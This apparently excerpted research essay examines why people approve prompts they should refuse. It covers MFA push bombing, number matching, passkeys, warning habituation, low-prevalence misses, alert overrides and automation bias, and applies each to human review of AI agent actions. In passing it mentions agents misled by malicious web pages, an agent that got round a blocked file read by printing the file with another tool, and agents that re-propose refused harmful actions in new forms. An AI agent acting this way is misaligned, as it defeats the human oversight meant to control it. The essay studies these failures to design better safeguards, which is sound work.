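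Syed and colleagues tested a program that enforces part of their design. It rejected all 1,200 invalid requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. The requests were synthetic records with neatly separated fields, so the program did not have to decode real transactions. The tests therefore show that the rules work as written, but give little evidence of how often the rules would obstruct an exchange's business.

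Syed and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker controls the source that certifies what the customer asked for. The malicious requests passed, and only a separate spending limit contained the loss. Policy checks can therefore fail the way the three signers did if the checker takes its facts from a system the attacker controls, or if the attacker can edit the rules.

A strict policy suits a cold wallet because the wallet does only a few things, nearly all of them alike. Someone who tries a new trading site every week has no such pattern. Refusing every unfamiliar contract would block much of what they want to do, but allowing them all would let in malicious ones, so somebody still has to read the request.

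## What do attacks with repeated login prompts show?

Login prompts take far less reading than wallet transactions, yet people still approve logins that someone else started. The prompts are a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which users prove who they are with something more than a password. According to CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, the user enters a username and password, the login service sends a request to an app on the user's phone, and the user approves it.

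The service sends this request whenever anyone enters the right password. A thief who has the password can therefore trigger a prompt on the owner's phone, and send another each time the owner refuses or ignores it. CISA warns that attackers can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time. Security companies call the technique "push bombing" or "MFA fatigue".

In September 2022 an intruder used repeated login prompts to get into the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts, gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack, posted a message to the whole company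 and downloaded internal messages. Uber did not say how many requests the contractor received or why they accepted one.

### How often people accept

Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A request is "simple" if the user can approve it without any information from the login screen.

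Suppose that a user accepts each fraudulent prompt with probability p, and that their responses are independent. The chance of refusing all of n prompts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of accepting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker needs the account owner to approve only one prompt. If the owner independently approves each prompt with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one approval is about 5% after 5 prompts, 10% after 10 and 39% after 50.

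But Weinert's 1% is a share of users, and the formula treats it as a chance that applies to every user at every prompt. If instead one user in ten has a 10% chance of accepting any given prompt, and the other nine never accept a login they didn't start, the first prompt still succeeds against 1% of users. After 10 prompts, 6.5% of users have accepted at least one. After 50, 9.9% have, and the share can never exceed 10%. The formula also leaves out the effect of earlier prompts on the account owner, who may give in out of annoyance, or may realise that something is wrong and change the password.

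Cisco Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco, used data from Duo, Cisco's login-approval service, to examine 15,000 real push attacks on businesses between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% and ignored or reported most of the others. Talos's phrase "sent push attacks" leaves it unclear whether the 5% refers to whole attacks or to single requests. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

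This doesn't fit well with the idea that dozens of prompts wear an owner down. If attackers always kept going to 50 prompts and each had a 1% chance of being accepted, only about one acceptance in eight would come within the first five. The actual share is higher partly because attackers rarely persist. Talos infers that they send each user a few requests, mostly within a minute of each other, and move on if nobody responds. Talos does not report how many attacks of each length failed, so we can't tell whether people become more likely to accept after repeated prompts. Still, most of the successful attacks were probably too short to exhaust anyone.

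The formula is more accurate for prompts sent to different people than for repeated prompts to one person, because different employees' decisions are closer to independent. If a thief has the passwords of 20 employees, and each employee has a 5% chance of letting the thief in, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This helps explain how a low acceptance rate can lead to many break-ins. In the first quarter of 2024, the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Talos responded to was that users accepted fraudulent requests.

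### Mistaken rather than exhausted

Attackers seem to choose times when a login request will look normal. In the US data from Duo, fraudulent requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people log in for the day. The peak is only indirect evidence about users, because it doesn't show when they accept requests.

Duo illustrates a related mistake with an imagined employee on holiday, who denies one unexpected request and then receives another. The employee considers the second request, wrongly concludes that it comes from the VPN at home (a private connection to the company's network) reconnecting by itself, and accepts it.

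It is easiest for account owners to approve an attacker's login prompt by mistake when they are logging in themselves. Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication*, simulated this with 75 pairs of a legitimate user and an attacker logging in at the same time. Only 5% of people raised doubts about the requests, and most approved both. Prompts may include a location, but it is often too coarse to tell two logins apart, and an attacker can fake it.

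Prakash and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a habit of tapping "Approve" without looking at the details. They add that some users find several requests at once normal, because slow mobile networks often cause them. *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of Duo, makes this second explanation plausible. Timed-out requests were the largest category of failed Duo logins, and a genuine user whose request times out has to start another. Participants also commonly complained about repeated daily prompts.

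The word "fatigue" therefore covers several problems. Some account owners know that the request isn't theirs and accept it to stop the interruptions. Others have answered so many genuine requests that habituation leads them to approve without thinking. Duo calls an attacker's repeated prompts "push harassment" and uses "push fatigue" for the inattention that constant logins produce. Neither term fits an owner who mistakes the attacker's login for their own, which can happen on the first prompt. Sending fewer prompts would do little to help that owner, who needs a way to tell which login the request belongs to.

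### Comparing a code and typing one

One way to link a request to a login is to show the same short code on the login screen and the phone, and tell users to approve only if the codes match. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested this with 65 people, who each made 24 logins. In half of the logins the codes differed, as they would if the request came from an attacker's login. Participants refused about 50% of the mismatched requests (the catch rate) and about 3% of the matching ones (the false refusal rate).

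This detection rate may mean that participants compared the codes about half the time and otherwise approved without looking. Jubur and colleagues describe it as close to chance, but people who were guessing would also have refused half of the genuine logins. Longer codes made no significant difference. Afterwards, 41.5% of participants said they had always checked the code, and 72% rated their confidence in the method's security at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had explained the codes shortly beforehand, and half of the test logins were attacks. People who rarely meet an attack would probably check less.

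The US standards agency NIST has stopped accepting this method for the same reason. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that users may approve a request without comparing the codes, and requires them to transfer the code from one device to the other. Picking the code from a short list is not enough, because users could guess it.

Number matching meets this requirement by making the user type a number from the login screen into the phone app. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the account owner has nothing to type. This protects owners who are annoyed, distracted or confused, because they can't approve the request with a tap. If the owner and an attacker log in at the same moment, the owner types the number from their own screen, which should not match the attacker's request.

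Weinert reported that number matching, together with a display of the app and location, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" in studies of live customer environments. He gave no figures and did not separate the effects of the two measures, and Microsoft was promoting its own product. A large effect is still credible because the account owner does not have the number needed to approve an attacker's login. Microsoft began turning on number matching for all users of its app's push notifications on 8 May 2023, and users cannot opt out, according to Microsoft's *How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*.

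The protection can still fail if someone desperate to stop the prompts types a number at random. Weinert described a two-digit code, which a random guess would match about one time in a hundred. NIST now requires codes of at least six digits. An attacker can also phone the owner, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number.

A fake login page can defeat number matching without a phone call. The victim enters a password on the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it to the real service. The server can then copy the real service's number onto the fake page, where the victim reads it and types it into the app. Cisco Talos describes a kit called Tycoon 2FA that relays logins this way and captures the session cookie, a token that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who has the cookie can use the account without another prompt.

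Attackers have moved towards such detours, though they still send repeated prompts. In Cisco Talos' *Identity-based threats* (2025), bursts of push requests made up 22% of attacks on MFA in 2024, second to password guessing at 53%. In 2025, attacks that compromise or add a login device rose by 178%, which Talos attributes largely to phone calls that trick administrators into registering an attacker's device. In the second quarter of 2026, Talos found abuse of authentication in 65% of the incidents it handled, up from 35% the quarter before. The methods it lists include MFA fatigue, fake login pages and stolen session tokens, but it does not give the share of each. These figures all come from attacks or incidents that one company recorded, so they don't show how often an average user accepts a fraudulent request.

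### Taking the decision away from the user

Passkeys avoid the problem because the user doesn't have to judge whether a login is genuine. When someone registers a passkey, their device creates a secret key and ties it to the website's address. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser passes the site's address to the device. If the address matches the registered one, the device signs the challenge once the user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no matching key to use.

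Talos recommends replacing push approvals with FIDO2 and WebAuthn, the standards behind passkeys. With passkeys, a thief who enters a stolen password on another computer cannot send the user a push request. The user still confirms each login, but software checks that the site's address matches the one the passkey was registered for, and repetition does not make that check less reliable. Where passkeys are not yet feasible, Talos recommends number matching, which CISA also treats as an interim measure.

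Passkeys do not prevent the theft of a session cookie after login. They also depend on the security of the user's computer. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) describes how, on a compromised machine, a user can touch a security key to log in to one site and unknowingly authorise a login to another.

### What carries over to agents

Number matching is poorly suited to agent approvals because it separates the user's session from a stranger's, and an agent's approval prompt comes from the user's own session. Microsoft waives number matching for a similar reason when someone signs in to one of its mobile apps on the phone that also holds their Authenticator app. The person can just answer yes or no. Microsoft says this adds no risk because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login.

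If a developer had to copy a code from the terminal before each command, the code would prove that somebody was present, but not that they wanted the command to run. Proof of presence has some use when an agent controls the mouse and keyboard, since the agent could otherwise click "yes" on its own request. In that case, the person would have to enter the code on a device the agent cannot reach.

The method behind passkeys is also hard to apply to agent approvals. Software can check whether a login is going to the right site by comparing two addresses, but it usually has no record of whether the user wants a particular file deleted.

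Mistaken context may be a bigger problem with agents than with logins. A login attacker has to pick a moment when the request will seem normal, but an agent's request typically arrives during a task the user started. If users ask themselves "Did I start this?", as an account owner would with a login prompt, they will answer yes even when a malicious web page has misled the agent. The experiment by Prakash and colleagues, in which a fraudulent request arrived during the user's own login, is therefore a closer comparison than a burst of prompts at midnight.

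Limits on the number of prompts are easier to apply to agent approvals. NIST says that login services should limit the rate or total number of push requests they send after the last successful login. The repeated-prompt formula shows the value of a similar limit for agents. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful proposals, and an agent keeps proposing the same harmful action in different forms. If the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 65% after ten attempts, but 27% if the harness stops the agent after three. These chances should be lower if the reviewer remembers the earlier refusals, and may be higher if the reviewer gets tired of refusing.

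The limit would need a different design for agents, though. A genuine login normally needs one approval, so a low cap causes the user little trouble, whereas a well-behaved agent may need dozens of approvals for a long task. Counting refusals makes more sense, especially repeated attempts at something the user has already refused. The harness would have to recognise those attempts even when the agent switches tools, as in the incidents where an agent that could not open a file with one tool printed it with another.

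A refused request can also be a sign that a password has been stolen, because the login service asks for approval only after someone has entered the correct password. CISA advises organisations to investigate every refusal. Microsoft's system can automatically raise an account's risk level when a suspicious login fails to get approval. Weinert recommends using the higher risk level to trigger a required password change, which stops the attacker from sending more prompts.

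A refused agent action is weaker evidence of an attack than a refused login prompt, because the user may prefer another way of doing the task. A harness could ask users to mark refusals that may point to an attack, for example with a separate button for "I never asked for this".

Alerting the user would not be enough on its own. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024) had people create an account for what they believed was a psychology study. A week later, the researchers emailed 119 of them about a login they had not made. Only 22% changed their password, and 9% later said the login was their own. The account held little of value, and 6% gave this as their reason for doing nothing, so people might react more often to a warning about their bank. But an agent can do a lot of damage before the user reads a warning. It would be safer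 for the harness to pause the agent and suspend its access to accounts and files until someone has checked where the request came from.

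## Why do people stop reading a prompt that keeps coming back?

Some people have approved a stranger's login because they had answered so many genuine requests that they tapped "Approve" without looking. Three processes can produce this reflex. People respond less to something they have seen many times (habituation). They miss rare things even when looking for them. They also learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. An agent's approval prompts create the conditions for all three, because the same box appears dozens of times and few of the commands in it are harmful, so nearly every prompt is a false alarm. A remedy for one process may not help with the others.

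### Habituation

Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. Fifteen people had one scanner session a day for five days, looking at 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 40 computer security warnings, which appeared four times a day. Participants rated how serious each warning was, so they had a reason to look.

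As the warnings repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on them. The number of stops fell by about a quarter of a stop with each repetition, or three quarters over a day's four viewings, and about half of that loss was regained overnight. The average fell from 9.1 stops on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers added new images every day to distinguish this decline from tiredness.

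Spending less time on a repeated message does not always lead to worse decisions, since someone who recognises the message doesn't need to reread it. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of warning research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. They may have been neglecting the message or just reading it efficiently.

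Vance et al. therefore ran a second experiment that measured decisions. They built an Android app store, told 102 students that it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a box listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told never to install an app that asked for any of four forbidden permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. Each student saw about five boxes a day, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission.

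At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden requests. By the end, students whose permission box always looked the same refused 55%. The permissions listed in the box changed from app to app, much as the command changes in an agent's approval prompt.

The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional box lowered the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by acceptances) by about 2.7%, so after 70 boxes the odds had fallen to about 15% of their starting value.

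Habituation may not explain all of this. Nobody suffered any harm from installing a forbidden app, so the students may have concluded that the permissions were safe. Vance et al. acknowledge this possibility but reply that a second group, whose boxes kept changing in appearance, had just as little to fear and still refused 76% at the end. This shows that appearance matters, but the second group's refusals also fell, from 87%, and something other than a familiar look may have caused part of that fall.

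### New prompts that look familiar

People can be habituated to a prompt they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (*Trained to accept?*, 2010) tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They report that polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people this habit.

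In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this carry-over directly. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click away a notification about their score. Some people saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notification, and others saw one after the fifteenth, after they had dismissed 14 notifications.

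The people who had dismissed notifications paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, especially when it looked like the notifications. To check whether fatigue was the cause, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Tired participants would have responded more slowly to the duck too. They did not, so the researchers concluded that fatigue did not explain the effect.

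This is a problem for agents that use the same approval box for every action. A developer who has approved `npm test` thirty times has also practised approving the command that deletes a database, if both appear in the same frame with the same button. A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three further experiments in which the carry-over shrank when warnings differed from notifications in appearance or in how people responded to them. It adds that the carry-over can occur even in people who consciously distinguish warnings from notifications.

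### Rare harms are easy to miss

A reviewer who is not habituated can still miss a harmful command because such commands are rare. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report whether it is there. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to it.

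One cause is that people stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image and answered "absent" faster when targets were rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage when there is rarely anything to find.

People also demand more evidence before they report a target. This can be reasonable. Suppose a share p of an agent's proposals is harmful, and a reviewer notices something odd about one of them. Refusing is the better choice if

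(how much likelier the oddity is in a harmful proposal than in a harmless one) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed harm)

If p is 1% and both mistakes are equally bad, the oddity has to be 99 times as likely in a harmful proposal as in a harmless one to justify refusing. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, anything even slightly more likely in a harmful proposal is enough to justify refusing. So a reviewer can be right to approve an odd formatting command but wrong to approve an equally odd command that touches the only copy of a customer database. A reviewer who applies the same standard to both will be too lenient about the database.

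Visual search studies provide only indirect evidence, because judging a command takes more than spotting a shape. Still, a reviewer who expects nothing to be wrong has the same reasons as people in those studies to stop early and explain away anything odd.

### Dismissing alarms that are usually false

Hospital prescribing software flags particular dangers, unlike a visual search task, where nothing suggests that a particular image is dangerous. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert.

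Doctors override most drug alerts. At one hospital, 92,272 orders produced 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of them (*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2023). *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review that found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres, where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

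Many alerts are irrelevant, for example because the patient has already taken the drug without trouble, and doctors are right to override them. The rise over nine years could mean doctors became quicker to dismiss alerts, or that the software produced more irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alarms turn overriding into a habit, so clinicians also overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

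Dismissing a single prompt unread can be sensible. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and reading each takes 20 seconds, a reviewer spends more than five and a half hours reading for each harmful action they could stop. That isn't worth the time if the harm is an hour of lost work, but it is if a company's customer records are at stake. Reviewers who see both kinds of request in the same stream will tend to stop reading the common, low-stakes ones, and then stop reading the others too.

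An approval prompt from an agent is also vaguer than a drug alert. It usually appears because the action belongs to a category that requires permission, whether or not this particular action is suspicious. A user who has approved hundreds of these prompts without regret has learned that they are almost no indication of danger.

### Warnings that most people heeded

People do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million real warnings. Some were about sites that spread malicious software (malware) or steal passwords (phishing). Others appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, which can mean that someone is intercepting the connection but often means that the owner has set up the site badly.

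| Warning | Continued to the site | False alarms | Clicks needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.2% | very few | 1 |
| Firefox, phishing | 9.1% | very few | 1 |
| Chrome, phishing | 18.0% | very few | 2 |
| Chrome, malware | 23.2% | very few | 2 |
| Firefox, unverified site | 33.0% | many | 3 |
| Chrome, unverified site | 70.2% | many | 1 |

All six warnings filled the whole page and discouraged people from continuing, so forceful design alone cannot explain why users heeded five of them and not the sixth. The four that users ignored least often were nearly always right, because they were based on a list of dangerous sites with so few errors that Akhawe and Felt treat the errors as negligible.

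The warnings were also infrequent. Over about five weeks, copies of Chrome that showed a given type of warning showed, on average, about three for malware, two for phishing, or four for unverified sites. Someone working with an agent can see more prompts than that in ten minutes.

Another problem with Chrome's warning about unverified sites was that it returned on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one such site and visits another nine times. This person ignores nine out of ten warnings in Chrome but only one out of two in Firefox. Part of the gap between the browsers therefore comes from counting repeat warnings. Akhawe and Felt also hypothesize that the repetition wore down Chrome users' attention, but they did not test this.

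The timing data fit the hypothesis. Chrome users saw errors for unrecognised certificate issuers more often than any other type of identity error. They continued past these errors 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and did so faster.

People can ignore even an accurate warning when it is about something they already trust. The share of Chrome users who continued past malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt think this was partly because well-known sites sometimes loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, and visitors did not believe that a site they knew could be unsafe. Users of coding agents may similarly disbelieve a warning about an assistant that has worked well for them for months.

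Technical skill did not clearly help either. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, continued past Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, which is a concern for agents used mostly by programmers.

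The low rates in the table don't fully apply to agents, because people usually lose little by leaving a suspicious website, while refusing an agent's request interrupts a task the user has asked for. But the browser data suggest that people will stop for a prompt that rarely appears and is nearly always right.

### Changing the prompt or slowing the answer

Of the changes to a warning's design, varying its appearance has the best evidence of a lasting effect. Vance et al. made 16 versions of their permission box, half of them animated, and gave each student in one group a different set of four every four days. After three weeks, these students' refusal rate for forbidden requests was 21 percentage points higher than that of students whose box never changed. Each additional box lowered the odds of refusing by about 1.2% in the group with varying boxes, compared with 2.7% in the other group.

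Variation slowed the decline without stopping it. Each student saw only about 70 boxes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a thousand. The analysis covered only forbidden requests, so it gives a catch rate but no false refusal rate. Students with the changing box may have refused more of the safe apps too.

**Forced delays** have a weaker record. They give people more time to look, but no reason to expect to find anything. In the wallet experiment by Guan and colleagues, a delay before confirmation led more people to cancel phishing requests, but that does not establish that a delay still works after weeks of use. Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly in visual search, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this did not improve the detection of rare targets.

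Extra clicks seem to do little to stop people from dismissing a warning. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to pass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Firefox's warning about an unverified site took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt infer that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

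Designers can also make people **handle the important detail**, for instance by requiring them to type a folder's name before an agent deletes it. Number matching for logins works the same way. The 2025 experiments on carry-over lend some support to this approach, because habits people had formed on notifications were less likely to affect their response to warnings that had to be answered differently.

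Neither result shows how well this works for an agent's commands, or how long the effect lasts. Someone who types "invoices" has read the folder's name, but may not have noticed that the command also deletes the backups. If every prompt requires typing, the typing could become a habit too. The method therefore makes most sense for a few serious actions, which it also sets apart from routine ones.

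### Planting known errors

Airport screening systems sometimes insert a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray picture of a real bag, and tell the screener immediately afterwards if they have caught a test. Screeners who score too low over a month have to take further training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring. They wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find the real ones.

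Researchers had 102 students search for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them similar-looking Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. The test condition added 50 displays with feedback. Half of the students saw these in a block in the middle, where every second display had a T. The others saw them scattered among the real displays, and all 50 contained a T.

Both versions helped students find more of the targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students had not simply started to answer "present" more often. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, the same remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection but also raised false alarms.

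The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the planted displays helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, as it showed that the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planting fake deletion commands might therefore help reviewers spot deletions but not a leaked password.

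A fourth experiment indicated that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. The method therefore adds a lot of reviewing. With 50 scattered tests, the share of displays containing a T rose from 10% to 25%. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are harmful, the harness would have to add 320 fake ones to reach the same 25%. Adding fewer might still help, but probably less.

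Results from medical screening also give reason for caution. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection beyond what double screening achieves.

Becker and colleagues recount other failed attempts to cure the low-prevalence effect. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at made no difference. Asking them to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but this method selects an item in every image, including the harmless ones. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target, people missed rare targets again. A prompt to pick the riskiest of ten commands could have the same problem, because the reviewer still has to decide whether to refuse the chosen command.

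### Proposals for people who review agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose several such measures for organisations whose staff oversee agents. Some come from earlier research and others are new, but the paper reports no trial of any of them with people who review agents' actions.

They suggest tracking how long reviewers take. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention may be slipping. The browser data make this plausible. Nearly half of the people who continued past Chrome's warning about unverified sites decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left decided within 3.5 seconds. A very short review time is good evidence that someone has not read a long command, but a long one is weak evidence that they have, since they may have been answering email.

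Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one would take a break, move to other work or get more training. Because canaries are meant to measure a reviewer's catch rate, the organisation needs fewer of them than it would to make harm seem common. But ten would be too few for a precise estimate, since a reviewer who catches 8 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. The harness would also have to block planted actions even if the reviewer approves them. And reviewers who come to see every alarming prompt as a drill could take a real one less seriously.

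Mitchell and colleagues themselves point out that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever is measured, so a reviewer who knows that quick approvals attract attention can wait ten seconds and then click. Some evidence suggests that observation helps. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more targets when a camera recorded them, although rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

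Their proposals for rotation include moving people between tasks, alternating between work with and without AI, and splitting long-running oversight into shifts. The habituation experiments modestly support these proposals. In the app store study, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next forbidden request, although this result was on the edge of statistical significance. But the students had every night and weekend off, and their refusals still fell over the three weeks. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

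A replacement reviewer would be less habituated to the agent's prompts, but would still see many harmless requests and few harmful ones. Rotating reviewers also can't help a developer who works alone.

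## Why do people accept a machine's proposal they could see is wrong?

A reviewer who has seen only a few prompts and reads each one can still approve a harmful action because a machine proposed it. This is automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes them as commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them to. A developer who lets an agent delete a folder they know the project needs makes a commission error. If the harness marks risky commands in red, a developer who approves a dangerous command because it is unmarked makes an omission error.

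A closely related problem is automation complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system too little because it usually works, and so may never see the evidence that it has gone wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both problems and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Users of agents are often in this position, because they delegate one task largely to work on another.

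Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected people working in teams. This makes sense if attention is the problem, because expertise doesn't help people judge a command they aren't looking at. People who practice with a system that rarely fails also learn that checking it seldom reveals a mistake.

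### Radiologists and a pretend AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of what they believed was an AI. For each mammogram, the supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had chosen these suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

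| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong suggestions better than the other groups but still misrated more than half of the images that came with one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger. All the groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so you couldn't tell from those cases alone who was checking the suggestions and who was copying them.

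*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, adds that radiologists spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have been getting used to the software or coming to rely on it.

The experiment included only five very experienced readers, so the figure for that group is imprecise, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez (2026) also points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The high error rate inflates the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily inflate the share of wrong suggestions that people follow, because users would have even less reason to doubt a system that was wrong once in a hundred cases.

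A bigger problem is that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without the AI, which they acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate 60% of the images correctly, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would rate only 30% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points, and they would have made most of the errors anyway.

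### Would they have made the same mistake alone?

A trial of physicians in Pakistan has a similar gap. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

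The physicians given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered performance only in the three altered ones, the drop in those three was about twice the average drop.

The trial doesn't show that the training was useless. Sánchez notes that it included no untrained physicians, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. The comparison group also received correct advice rather than none, so some of the gap reflects help that the misled physicians didn't get. They might have scored little better without ChatGPT.

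People sometimes agree with a machine's wrong proposal because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Over two thirds of the apparent deference was therefore doctors and the AI making the same mistakes because the cases were hard. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

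The AI also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up, and the paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Other studies with an unaided comparison do suggest that wrong output makes people miss things they would otherwise have seen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

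The evidence for omission errors is similar. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, says that the readers also looked at these cancers less when they had the AI prompts.

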